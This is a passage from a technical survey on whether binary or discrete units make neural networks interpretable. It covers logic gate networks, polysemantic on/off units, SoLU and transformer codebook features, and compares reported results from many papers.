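Petersen and colleagues introduced differentiable logic gate networks in 2022. Each unit takes two binary inputs and applies one of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs, such as AND, OR or XOR (true when exactly one input is true). A single step unit can compute all of these except XOR and its opposite. *From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) explains that during training, each unit outputs a weighted mixture of continuous versions of all 16 functions, such as ab for AND and a + b − ab for OR. Training adjusts the weights, and afterwards each unit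 keeps only the function with the largest weight. To classify an input, the network counts how many output gates are on for each class and chooses the class with the most.

A few words can completely describe any unit in these networks, such as "on when gate 12 and gate 40 are both on". *Learning Interpretable Differentiable Logic Networks for Time-Series Classification* (2025) describes a closely related design as producing "a clear, human-readable logical formula". Whether a person can use the formula depends on how many gates it has.

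The networks in Suh and Jha's (2026) *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* are small enough that a person could realistically read them. They turn continuous inputs into yes/no conditions with learned thresholds, and they also learn which gates to connect. One network classifies patients as healthy or as having hepatitis C. It uses four of the 12 available inputs and 22 arithmetic and logical operations, and it is 93.63 percent accurate (averaged over the classes). An ordinary network for the same task needs about 14,600 operations and is 98.1 percent accurate.

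For one patient, the network produced eight votes for disease and seven for healthy. Suh and Jha explain the diagnosis by tracing the eight votes back to three blood measurements. Alkaline phosphatase was above 40.62 units per litre, and the liver enzymes AST and GGT were at most 55.09 and 36.22. But disease won by only one vote, and the explanation leaves out the seven votes for healthy. Doctors usually treat raised AST and GGT as signs of liver damage, so it is strange that low values counted towards disease. A doctor who reads the rule can notice this and question it, which would be much harder with an ordinary network.

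Suh and Jha trained several versions of their logic networks on 20 tabular datasets. Most versions also learned from the outputs of an ordinary network. Even when the version with the best test result is chosen for each dataset, the logic networks beat the ordinary network on only three datasets and tied on one. Some of the 16 losses were tiny, but others were large. At recognizing letters of the alphabet, for example, the best logic network scored 75.5 percent and the ordinary network 97.0 percent.

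Images require far more gates. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports 98.92 percent on MNIST with two layers of 8,000 gates. By learning the connections as well as the gates, its method needed almost 50 times fewer gates for a similar accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues (2026), in *ResoLUT*, compare published networks with their own:

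| Network | Size | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| LILogic Net (2026) | 256,000 gates | 60.98% |
| DiffLogic Net (2022) | 5.12 million gates | 62.14% |
| LogicTreeNet-B (2024) | 16 million gates | 80.17% |
| LogicTreeNet-G (2024) | 61 million gates | 86.29% |
| ResoLUT-20, double size (2026) | 12.8 million four-input tables | 95.66% |

Simplifying the logic after training removes some gates, but not nearly enough for a person to read the circuit. *Light Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (2025) mentions an earlier circuit that reached 85 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and still had just under 29 million gates after simplification.

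The gates are hard to interpret not only because there are so many, but also because they feed into one another. A gate in the sixth layer can depend on up to 2⁶ = 64 input bits, and a truth table for 64 bits has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ rows. Brändle and colleagues point out that 64 bits are only 0.7 percent of the input for small colour images. They suggest this as one reason why their six-layer networks could not match an ordinary network at distinguishing more than 100 classes of photographs. More layers would let each output depend on more of the image, but would also make its formula longer. Each class score is also a vote among the output gates, and Petersen and colleagues used up to 102,400 gates per class. A reader would therefore have to interpret a much larger version of the majority vote, in which each vote is the output of its own formula.

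Adding gates can also produce many that do nearly the same thing. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the small trees of gates in a layer differ from one another. When they made the layers four times as wide, the average difference fell from 3.05 to 1.86, and accuracy levelled off. Wide layers helped more when the network could choose between groups of gates for each input, but the researchers say that logic gate networks still lag behind mature designs. In earlier designs, accuracy also levels off or gets worse as layers are added. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (2026) presents a design whose accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 continues to rise with depth.

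ResoLUT is much more accurate than the others in the table, but it is only partly binary. Fojcik and colleagues start from a trained ResNet, a standard image network in which each block of layers adds a correction to a running total. They replace its layers one at a time with lookup tables that have four binary inputs, and keep the running total as a whole number with several bits. In a smaller, eight-layer version, they rounded this total more coarsely, then trained the network briefly to compensate. Three bits kept the full accuracy, two bits lowered it by 0.83 percentage points, and a single bit lowered it by 4.85. This was a single run on one network, but it suggests that the gain in accuracy depends partly on values with more than two levels. Each lookup table is easy to read on its own, but a reader still has to work out what larger or smaller values of the numbers connecting them mean,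 as with any graded activation.

### Small size or steps?

The readable examples use steps, but they also have few units, few inputs per unit and named inputs. One can judge how much the steps help by imagining the house-price model with ReLU units instead. The model might add $2,000 for every $1,000 of income above $28,200, rather than a flat $60,000. The reader would have to multiply, but would still have five short conditions about three familiar quantities. The sudden jump of $101,000 would also disappear.

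The steps do simplify the model, which has only 18 cases. Once a reader knows that the income is above $65,460, its exact value no longer matters. With binary inputs, steps also let us write the whole model in logic and prove properties of it.

Step activations alone do not produce a compact set of rules. In Leblanc and Germain's comparison, the compact rules came from a greedy algorithm that added units one at a time and limited each to two inputs. Many of the competing networks also had step activations, but they had 100 to 1,000 units per layer and, in some cases, millions of weights, and nobody has proposed reading them by hand. Leblanc and Germain tried to shrink two of the better ones by repeatedly removing half of the remaining weights and retraining, but by the time these networks were as small as those from the greedy algorithm, they were much less accurate.

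A fair test would compare step and ReLU networks with the same number of units, the same number of inputs per unit and similar accuracy. People would try to predict each network's output for new cases, or say what change to an input would alter that output. Neither Leblanc and Germain nor Suh and Jha ran such a test, so their work shows that small step networks can be readable, but not that the step activations make them readable.

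Named inputs may matter even more than size. A rule about income is easy to understand, but a rule about three pixels does little to explain what makes a digit a zero, even though a pixel is defined as precisely as income. Rules about unnamed hidden units have the same problem.

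## Whether an on/off unit stands for one concept

To name a hidden unit in a larger network, someone has to find a concept that covers the inputs that switch it on. A step activation does not guarantee that such a concept exists.

### Eight topics in three units

Suppose a network has three on/off units and must keep track of which of eight topics a text is about. Three units have 2³ = 8 on/off patterns, so each topic can have its own:

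| Topic | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | off | off | off |
| Chess | off | off | on |
| Soup | off | on | off |
| Tax law | off | on | on |
| Penguins | on | off | off |
| Violins | on | off | on |
| Weddings | on | on | off |
| Python code | on | on | on |

Each unit is on for four unrelated topics. Unit 1, for example, is on for penguins, violins, weddings and Python code, and the best description of it is that list. The next layer can still recover every topic exactly. A step unit that switches on when unit 1 − unit 2 + unit 3 is at least 2 responds only to violins, and similar units can detect the other seven topics.

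On/off units can also form codes that are easy to read. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several ways to represent coloured shapes with such units. With four shapes in four colours, a local code needs 16 units, one for each combination, such as a green square. A compositional code needs eight, one for each colour and each shape, with two on at a time. A dense code needs only four, each on for eight of the 16 combinations. A reader could easily name the units in the first two codes but not in the third.

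Dense codes also limit what the network can represent and compute. They work only if topics never occur together. A text about both chess and soup would need units 2 and 3 to be on, but that is the pattern for tax law. Olah also points out that later units cannot select arbitrary sets of objects from a dense code. In the three-unit example, a single step unit can pick out only 104 of the 256 possible sets of topics. For instance, it cannot respond only to volcanoes and tax law. If each topic had its own unit, it could pick out any set.

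A network can therefore benefit from giving concepts their own units when those concepts often occur together. Sharing units does less harm when most concepts are rare and seldom occur together, as is probably true of text.

### What training rewards

Training favours whichever code gives better predictions. Bricken and colleagues work this out for the single on/off neuron mentioned earlier, which predicts better when it represents two concepts. In their example, four features, A to D, are equally common, only one is present at a time, and each has its own correct next token. The training loss is cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives the correct token.

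- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise has to guess among three. Its loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Training therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. The advantage is larger in the three-unit example. If each of the eight topics has its own next token, the dense code can bring the loss close to 0. If each unit stands for one topic instead, the network cannot tell the other five topics apart, and the loss is ⅝ × ln 5, or about 1.01.

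The result depends on the loss function. With squared error, both versions of the single neuron have a loss of 0.5, so Bricken and colleagues limit their argument to models trained with cross-entropy.

Bricken and colleagues also trained models in which only one neuron in a layer could be active at a time. Such a layer cannot use superposition or a dense code, because no two neurons are ever on together, but individual neurons still responded to several features. These experiments, which they describe only briefly, are close to a direct test of the assumption that on/off units are monosemantic, and the assumption failed.

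*Adjustable Bounded Rectifiers* (2015) examined a layer of 4,096 binary units in an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The researchers measured how often images from each class switched each unit on. Some units had a clear relation to meaning, while others had no obvious one. The researchers then removed pieces of an image until a unit's output flipped, and found units that responded to dogs, animals or car wheels. The same part of an image, such as a dog's face, could switch one unit on and another off, so a description of a binary unit may also have to mention what switches it off.

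Making an existing neuron binary could merge concepts that its activation strength used to distinguish. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) found that when a neuron in a Llama language model responds to several concepts, each concept tends to produce its own range of activation strengths, with limited overlap. A binary version of the neuron with its threshold below two of these ranges would give the same output for both concepts.

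### Computing with shared neurons

The three-unit code only stores concepts, but networks can also compute with concepts that share neurons. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) studied this in small networks that learn Boolean expressions. Their approach, combinatorial interpretability, is to look for patterns in the signs of the weights (positive, negative or zero) without examining activations.

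A single ReLU unit can compute the AND of two inputs that are each 0 or 1:

x₃ AND x₆ = ReLU(x₃ + x₆ − 1)

The AND of two inputs is 1 if both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network could use one on/off unit for each AND, or it could repeat the calculation on several units and let the groups for different ANDs overlap. Adler and colleagues call the second method feature channel coding, and the group of units for an AND is its code.

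Researchers trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden ReLU units. The inputs formed eight pairs, and the correct answer was "true" if both inputs in any pair were on. Each pair could have had its own hidden unit, but training produced overlapping codes. The pair x₃ and x₁₁ used units 0, 4, 6, 10, 12 and 15. Unit 4 also served three other pairs: x₀ and x₄, x₇ and x₁₅, and x₁ and x₁₄.

Unit 4 therefore responds much the same way to x₃ and x₁₁, which are a pair, as to x₃ and x₄, which are not. The network uses other units to tell these cases apart. x₃ and x₁₁ share six units, so together they produce a strong signal for "true". x₃ and x₄ share only units 0 and 4, and unit 3, which counts against "true", offsets their weaker signal.

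The inputs, the ANDs and the correct answer in this task are all binary, yet the features do not each have their own neuron. The hidden units are ReLUs, but the code would also work with step units. Each step unit could switch on when at least two of its inputs are on, and the next layer could count how many of the six units in a code are active.

Adler and colleagues hypothesize that gradient descent finds overlapping codes because they far outnumber codes with one neuron per feature, but they say this needs more evidence. If they are right, adding neurons will not be enough to give each feature its own neuron. Overlapping codes can still hold only a limited number of features. In tests with ANDs of four inputs and 16, 32 or 64 hidden units, errors began to build up when there were about as many ANDs as hidden units.

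Although single neurons were hard to interpret, Adler and colleagues could recover the whole formula from the weights. They matched each input with the other input whose weights to the hidden units were most similar in size, ignoring sign. This identified nearly all the pairs whenever the network had learned the task well. The method relies on each input belonging to only one pair, so it wouldn't work unchanged on a language model.

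Units designed to compute a known logical operation can still mix several concepts. In *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026), each unit computes either "A and B" or "A and not B" by design, so a reader knows how it combines A and B. But A and B are usually polysemantic, and only a small subset of the units can be read directly.

### Toy models with other activation functions

Several small experiments ask how the activation function affects superposition. They use the toy model from Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of features x into a shorter list of hidden values h and then tries to reconstruct it:

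h = Wx

x′ = f(Wᵀh + b)

W is a matrix of weights, Wᵀ is its transpose, and f is the activation function, originally ReLU. *The Effect of Activation Functions On Superposition in Toy Models*, a comparison from MIT, tried five others:

| Activation function | How features shared the hidden dimensions |
|---|---|
| ReLU | Often in pairs that point in opposite directions |
| GELU and SiLU (a similar function) | Usually at most two per dimension, with one dominant |
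| Sigmoid | In every dimension as soon as features were sometimes absent |
| Tanh | Hardly at all |
| SoLU | At every level of sparsity |

Sigmoid and tanh are the closest of these to a step. Both are S-shaped curves that level off at two values, 0 and 1 for sigmoid and −1 and 1 for tanh, and each is a rescaled version of the other, since tanh(z) = 2 × sigmoid(2z) − 1. Yet they gave opposite results, so levelling off at two values does not by itself determine how much features share dimensions. According to the MIT comparison, the difference comes from their ranges. The features being reconstructed lie between 0 and 1, so the negative half of tanh is useless, and the tanh model behaves almost as if it had no activation function.

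An informal follow-up repeated the experiment with 26 functions besides ReLU. Tanh and "hard" tanh again led to little superposition. Sigmoid and hard sigmoid led to so much superposition that the experimenter suspected a software error. The hard versions replace the curve with a sloping straight line that flattens at the two limits, so their outputs still vary continuously between those limits.

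Neither experiment tested a true step function. Replacing f with one would not have helped much, because f acts on the reconstruction. The features share the hidden values h, which have no activation function and stay continuous. A real test would apply the step function to h.

Another informal experiment compared ordinary toy models with BitLinear ones, whose weights can take only a few values. The BitLinear models had slightly less superposition at some levels of sparsity, most visibly when each feature was present in 3 percent of inputs. Otherwise, the two kinds of model arranged their features similarly. The experimenter warned against drawing strong conclusions from so little work. The experiment also changed only the precision of the weights and left the activations continuous.

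In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) applied different activation functions to hidden units. Their artificial data fell into 25 clusters, each with its own rule for predicting a number. They called a neuron specialized if its weights lined up with the directions that matter for one cluster, and measured what share of the neuron's total squared activation came from that cluster. This share would be 0.04 for a neuron that responded equally to all clusters and 1 for a neuron that responded only to its own.

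| Activation function | Specialized neurons, as a share of those in use | Average score of specialized neurons | Specialized with a score above 0.5, as a share of those in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 0.65 | 10% |
| GELU | 78% | 0.44 | 36% |
| ReGLU (gated, based on ReLU) | 44% | 0.95 | 42% |
| SwiGLU (gated, based on SiLU) | 58% | 0.67 | 41% |

The last column multiplies the share of specialized neurons by the share of those that scored above 0.5.

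ReLU and ReGLU neurons can switch off completely. Specialized ReLU neurons responded more exclusively to their own cluster than specialized GELU neurons did, and among the gated units, ReGLU neurons did so more than SwiGLU neurons. Two further experiments with 50 clusters gave the same result. This gives some support to the idea that a clean off state helps. But the ability to switch off does not make a neuron specialize. Far fewer of the ReLU neurons were specialized, so a neuron picked at random from those in use was more likely to be monosemantic in the GELU network. Abedsoltan and colleagues did not test step units, and their well-separated clusters are much simpler than the concepts in text or photographs.

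### Softmax linear units

The main historical test of an activation function designed for readability is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU, which Elhage and colleagues tested in language models with up to 50 billion parameters. It multiplies each unit's input by a fraction that depends on the whole layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

The fractions, known together as the softmax, add up to 1. GELU also multiplies each input by a number between 0 and 1, but this number depends only on the unit's own input. With SoLU, a unit with a large input reduces the outputs of the others. For a layer of four units:

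| Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.91, 0.02, 1.91, 0.02) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) |

SoLU passes a large value on a single unit through almost unchanged, but it reduces a pattern spread evenly over four units to a quarter of its strength. It therefore favors representing each feature with one unit.

Elhage and colleagues compared SoLU models with ordinary ones at five sizes, from 1 to 64 layers. An evaluator looked at 60 randomly chosen neurons from each model, without knowing which model each neuron came from. The evaluator spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 pieces of text that activated it strongly, and marked it as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations.

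In the models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons passed, a substantial difference across 240 neurons of each kind. In the 64-layer models, the figures were 33 and 42 percent. With only 60 neurons from each model, this gap is about five neurons and could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues did not know why the benefit shrank, but suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize.

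The researchers also found features in the SoLU models that they had not been able to find before, especially in the first layer. One neuron in a one-layer model responded to base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits, and made more base64 text likelier to follow. In larger models, separate neurons responded to the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Another responded to numbers only when they counted people.

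### How hidden features got back in

Without a layer norm (LayerNorm), SoLU reduced performance as much as making the model 30 to 50 percent smaller would, and the effect was greater in larger models. With LayerNorm, the SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger. All the blinded test results come from models with LayerNorm.

LayerNorm subtracts the average of a layer's values and divides by their standard deviation. It therefore undoes any change that multiplies the whole layer by the same number. Consider two sets of inputs to a layer of four units:

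| Inputs | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 4, 0) | (1.96, 0, 1.96, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.37, 0, 0.37, 0) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

The SoLU outputs show a strong pattern in the first case and a weak one in the second, but the next layer receives the same values in both, because the denominator in the SoLU formula is the same for every unit and LayerNorm cancels it. A network can therefore keep a feature spread over several units at low strength, and LayerNorm will amplify it when no stronger feature is present.

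Elhage and colleagues judged neurons by their activations before LayerNorm, where such features are easy to overlook. Their informal check of the neuron for "left" and "right" fits this explanation. They concluded that SoLU makes some features easier to understand but may make others harder to find than in an ordinary model.

LayerNorm may also account for part of the improvement in the blinded test. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the ordinary model and the SoLU model.

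After further experiments, Elhage and colleagues became more pessimistic about the test because they doubted that a neuron's strongest examples reveal much about its weaker activations. One evaluator, who was less willing to ignore small activations, rated only about 20 percent of ordinary neurons as interpretable, compared with 40 percent for the other two evaluators. That evaluator still rated about 60 percent of SoLU neurons as interpretable, so a stricter standard might have shown a larger benefit from SoLU, although this is one person's judgement.

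SoLU's outputs are continuous, not binary, and it makes small values smaller without setting a threshold. Its success in the blinded test shows that changing the activation function can make more neurons look interpretable at a glance, with little effect on performance. The test does not show that two-valued outputs would do the same, because SoLU works by making units compete. A layer of step units without such competition could still use the three-unit code.

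The problem with LayerNorm is more relevant to on/off units. A step unit cannot pass on a feature as a small value, but the network may need the information that small values would carry. The drop in performance when SoLU is used without LayerNorm suggests that blocking these values could make a model considerably less capable, unless the model carries the information in another way, such as through combinations of units or, as Quirke and colleagues suspect of their binary transcoders, through units that are on very often.

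### Work since SoLU

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons and scored how well these accounted for the neurons' activity. Training the models with different activation functions improved the scores, which is further evidence that the choice of function matters. But most descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

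*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU models uncommon and describes a later method that used them to draw graphs of the word sequences that activate each neuron. The method explained many more neurons, but not the more complex ones in later layers. *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) adapted SoLU for small image networks, again followed by LayerNorm.

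Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic gave up on designing language models without polysemantic neurons because of their experiments with one active neuron at a time. They had expected such models to perform worse but still be useful for research, but they concluded that the approach would not work at all. They turned to sparse autoencoders, whose squared-error loss avoids cross-entropy's particular incentive to merge features.

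Other researchers still design networks to be interpretable, but many now change something other than the activation function. Barez and colleagues list sparse weights and sparse attention among the options. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* forced most of a language model's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few dozen connections. This makes it easier to trace which neurons affect one another, whether their outputs are binary or continuous. A special activation function may also be less necessary than it seemed in 2022, since Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do.

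## Language models with discrete hidden states

Bricken and colleagues found that neurons stayed polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. But a layer that outputs 128 numbers can have a codebook of 10,000 codes, enough for each feature to have its own code even when features far outnumber neurons. Tamkin and colleagues tested whether language models would give each feature its own code, and how well the models would work if their hidden states had to be sums of a few codes.

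### How a codebook replaces an activation

Their models are transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. In each layer of a transformer, attention heads copy information from other tokens to the current one, and an MLP block, made of units like those described so far, processes the information at each token. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. Tamkin and colleagues put a codebook after each attention head, each MLP block, or both. When an activation vector reaches a codebook, three things happen:

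1. The codebook layer computes the cosine similarity between the activation a and every code c, which is a·c / (|a||c|). This is 1 if the two vectors point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.
2. It keeps the k codes with the highest similarity.
3. It replaces the activation with the sum of those codes.

Here is a codebook with four codes, applied to two different activations:

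| Code | Vector | Similarity to (3, 1) | Similarity to (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| B | (0, 2) | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| C | (1, 1) | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| D | (−2, 1) | −0.71 | −0.60 |

If k = 1 and the activation is (3, 1), the layer picks code A and passes on (2, 0). It would pass on the same vector if the activation were (30, 10), because cosine similarity ignores length. If the activation is (2, 1), code C is slightly closer and the output jumps to (1, 1). With k = 2, the layer would pick A and C in both cases and pass on their sum, (3, 1). (The real models also apply a layer norm first, which this example leaves out.)

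Tamkin and colleagues start from a trained model, insert the codebooks and continue training the whole network on the sum of two losses: the usual loss for predicting the next token, and the mean squared difference between the activation and the codes that replace it. That difference is 1 when (2, 0) replaces (3, 1). The second loss moves code A towards (3, 1) but doesn't move the activation towards the code. Without this second loss, the codes often kept getting longer, since their length doesn't affect which ones the layer picks. A straight-through estimator carries gradients past the discrete choice, and among the codes, only the chosen ones receive them.

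Tamkin and colleagues had to train the whole network to get accurate predictions. When they froze a 410-million-parameter model and trained only its codebooks, it predicted 31.2 percent of next tokens correctly, compared with 46.2 percent when they trained everything. The codebooks therefore do not uncover discrete states that the original network already had, and the researchers acknowledge that they are interpreting a new network.

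### A task with 100 known states

Tamkin and colleagues generated sequences from a finite-state machine so that they would know what the model ought to represent when they examined its codes. The machine has 100 states, numbered 00 to 99, and moves from each state to one of ten randomly chosen successors with equal probability. A small four-layer transformer receives a sequence such as 18-00-39 one digit at a time, so it has to combine two digits to identify a state and learn which states can follow.

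| Codebooks | Active codes per codebook (k) | Next-digit accuracy | Valid transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.36% | 96.77% |
| Attention | 1 | 46.33% | 96.39% |
| Attention and MLP | 1 | 45.27% | 63.65% |
| Attention and MLP | 4 | 46.04% | 76.32% |
| Attention and MLP | 16 | 46.32% | 91.53% |
| Attention and MLP | 128 | 46.38% | 95.82% |

Next-digit accuracy is low even without codebooks because the machine moves at random. The last column is more informative because it shows how often the model generates a transition that the machine allows.

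The researchers studied the model with codebooks at both places and k = 1. In its last three MLP blocks, they found codes for individual states. One code, for example, is active on the 0 of state 40. Other codes respond to a state plus the first digit of the next state. There are 686 possible combinations of this kind, but the MLP output has only 128 dimensions, too few for each combination to have its own.

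They then used each state code as a detector. Precision is the share of a detector's activations that are correct, and recall is the share of the relevant cases it finds. For each code, they searched for the neuron with the highest precision at the same recall. The codes averaged 97.1 percent precision, and the best neurons averaged 70.5 percent.

The codes also affect the model's predictions in the way their descriptions suggest. In 500 random cases, the researchers replaced the active state codes in the MLP blocks with codes for a different state, and the predictions shifted almost entirely to those for the new state. The match was even closer when they swapped codes that represent a state plus a digit. Changing a single MLP block had much less effect, so the network appears to store the state in several blocks.

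Some codes, however, stand for several states. Only 247 codes were ever active in the last MLP block, too few for each of the 686 combinations to have its own. States that share a code tend to have similar next-digit predictions, so the sharing makes sense for the task, but a label that names only one of those states would be wrong for the others. The researchers could not identify a pattern for some codes.

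A bigger problem is that the model with these readable codes makes an invalid transition more than a third of the time. A codebook of 10,000 has room for every state and combination many times over, so a shortage of codes can't be the cause. The block may need to pass on several pieces of information at once, or training may fail to find a good solution. Raising k to 128 nearly restores the original performance, but the model has 20 codebooks, so 2,560 codes are active at every digit. That many codes are hard to describe as a simple state, and the precision figures don't measure how readable they are.

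### Two language models

Tamkin and colleagues also added codebooks to a one-layer model with 21 million parameters, trained on children's stories, and to a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. The table compares versions fine-tuned on the same text:

| Model | Codebooks | Loss | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21M | None | 1.57 | 59.27% |
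| 21M | Attention, k = 8 | 1.66 | 57.91% |
| 21M | MLP, k = 100 | 1.57 | 59.47% |
| 410M | None | 2.41 | 50.52% |
| 410M | Attention, k = 8 | 2.74 | 46.68% |
| 410M | Attention, k = 64 | 2.55 | 48.44% |
| 410M | MLP, k = 100 | 3.03 | 42.47% |
| 410M | MLP, 16 groups with k = 64 each | 2.57 | 48.46% |
| 160M | None | 2.72 | 46.75% |

The small model loses little or no performance. The larger one, with eight codes per attention head, performs about as well as an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. Adding codebooks to its MLP blocks hurts performance more, unless the researchers split each block's output into 16 pieces and give each piece its own codebook. That version uses 16 × 64 = 1,024 active codes to represent a vector of 1,024 numbers, so it hardly simplifies the representation.

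The rest of the study uses the versions with k = 8 and codebooks only on the attention heads. The MLP blocks in these models still have continuous outputs, so only part of the hidden state is discrete. The discrete part is also large, since the 410M model has 384 codebooks (24 layers of 16 heads) with 10,000 codes each, and 3,072 codes are active at every token.

Tamkin and colleagues say in a short summary that accuracy usually falls by less than 5 percent even when a codebook reduces the information in an activation vector more than 100-fold. A reduction that large is consistent with replacing a whole vector of 1,024 numbers with eight codes. But each attention head in the 410M model outputs only 64 numbers, or 1,024 bits at 16 bits each. Replacing those with eight codes, which carry 91 bits, reduces the information about 11-fold.

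### What the codes respond to

Some codes in the larger model have clear meanings, such as months after a preposition, names starting with "B", or units of area. Others are active near the relevant word instead of on it. In the small model, a code for fighting is active on "the" in a sentence about two characters "fighting over the thread". Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores information on nearby tokens and retrieves it later through attention. The description "fighting" is still useful for this code, but someone who looked only at the words where it is active would miss it. The Stanford AI Lab summary says that many codes in the larger model "appear uninterpretable at a glance".

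To compare codes with neurons, the researchers chose codes that seemed to have simple meanings and wrote a search pattern (a regular expression) for each. For example, the pattern for a code active on years beginning with 2 matches any four-digit number that starts with 2. They then repeated the precision test, and the codes outperformed the best neurons by more than 30 percent on average.

This result is weak evidence about a typical code, because the researchers selected codes that looked simple and then wrote the patterns to fit them. A neuron could have an equally clear meaning that none of the patterns matched. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge a slight bias towards the codes, but say that an exhaustive search over "all 410 million neurons" makes up for some of it. The model has 410 million parameters, but far fewer neurons.

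Single neurons are also a weak baseline, both here and in the finite-state machine experiment. A codebook has thousands of entries that can point in any direction, but a continuous SAE has the same advantages. The experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of on/off codes from the benefit of a large, sparse dictionary. A better test would compare dictionaries of the same size with and without activation strengths, as Quirke and colleagues later did with SAEs.

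### Steering with codes

If a code represents a topic, switching it on should make the model write about that topic. Tamkin and colleagues looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens in a passage, kept those that seemed to track a topic, and switched them on at every token while the model generated text. They either replaced one of the eight active codes in each relevant attention head or replaced all eight with the topic code. The table gives the share of texts from the 410M model that mention the topic:

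| Topic | No steering | One code per head | All codes in the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition. If so, the gains from one code per head for films and songs are only five or six texts and could be due to chance. The gains from replacing all the codes are much too large to be due to chance. In the small model, one code per head raised mentions of dragons from 2.5 to 65 percent and of fire from 2.5 to 100 percent. In a later version of the paper, published in 2024, Tamkin and colleagues also report steering the gender of pronouns.

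The measure is generous, since any text containing the word "game" counts as being about video games. The researchers also note that the small model's steered stories are often incoherent. Still, the codes clearly influence what the models write about.

Steering also works in ordinary models, where researchers have done it by adding a vector to the activations. Tamkin and colleagues claim a modest advantage for codes, which is that the user doesn't have to try out different strengths for the vector.

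### Later work with codebooks

*Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) criticizes codebook features for changing the architecture, slowing the model down and relying mainly on qualitative evidence of interpretability. Tamkin and colleagues found that the 410M model generates text at about half its normal speed, even with a fast search for the nearest codes. Their evidence of interpretability includes quantitative results, but those for language models come from hand-picked codes and topics. A 2026 survey by Gao, Meng and colleagues, *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, still treats the method's behavior in larger models as an open question.

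Some later researchers use codebooks to describe a network without changing how it works. Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, train a codebook on the hidden states of a frozen model, which needs less computation than some ways of clustering them. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) learns a codebook that covers several layers at once. It compares its codes with SAEs, which Tamkin and colleagues did not do, and reports that the codes were better at finding coherent concepts that matter for predictions. Human participants could work out a model's prediction from a visualization of the codes 78 percent of the time, against 54 percent for clustering. But clustering also assigns each activation to one of a finite number of groups, so the human test compared two discrete methods. The models described in both papers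 remain continuous, so neither paper shows that a network with discrete states is easier to understand.

Other projects build discrete codes into the model. *Interpretable by AI Mother Tongue* (2025) converts a transformer's representations into a finite set of symbols, so researchers can count and trace its internal states. A symbol is easier to trace through a network than a vector, but researchers still have to find out what the symbol means.

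*Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) trains codes together with a decoder to try to guarantee that the codes have a meaning. The method compresses written reasoning into a sequence of codes, which become tokens in a language model's vocabulary, and the decoder learns to recover the original text from them. A person can then read the decoded reasoning, as long as the decoder translates the codes correctly. The codes represent steps of reasoning, so they don't explain what individual hidden units do.

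Researchers also use discrete states to improve performance. *Next Concept Prediction in Discrete Latent Space Leads to Stronger Language Models* (2026) describes a model that predicts discrete "concepts" that summarize its hidden states. The method splits each state into segments, each with its own codebook. Eight segments with 64 codes each, for example, would allow 64⁸, or about 280 trillion, combinations. This helps the model represent more, but there are again too many states to list.

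### Transformers that turn into programs

Tamkin and colleagues let a network learn its own codes, which someone must then interpret. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) restricts the network much more tightly, so that software can convert it into Python code after training. It builds on earlier work in the opposite direction, such as *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), which turns human-written programs into transformers.

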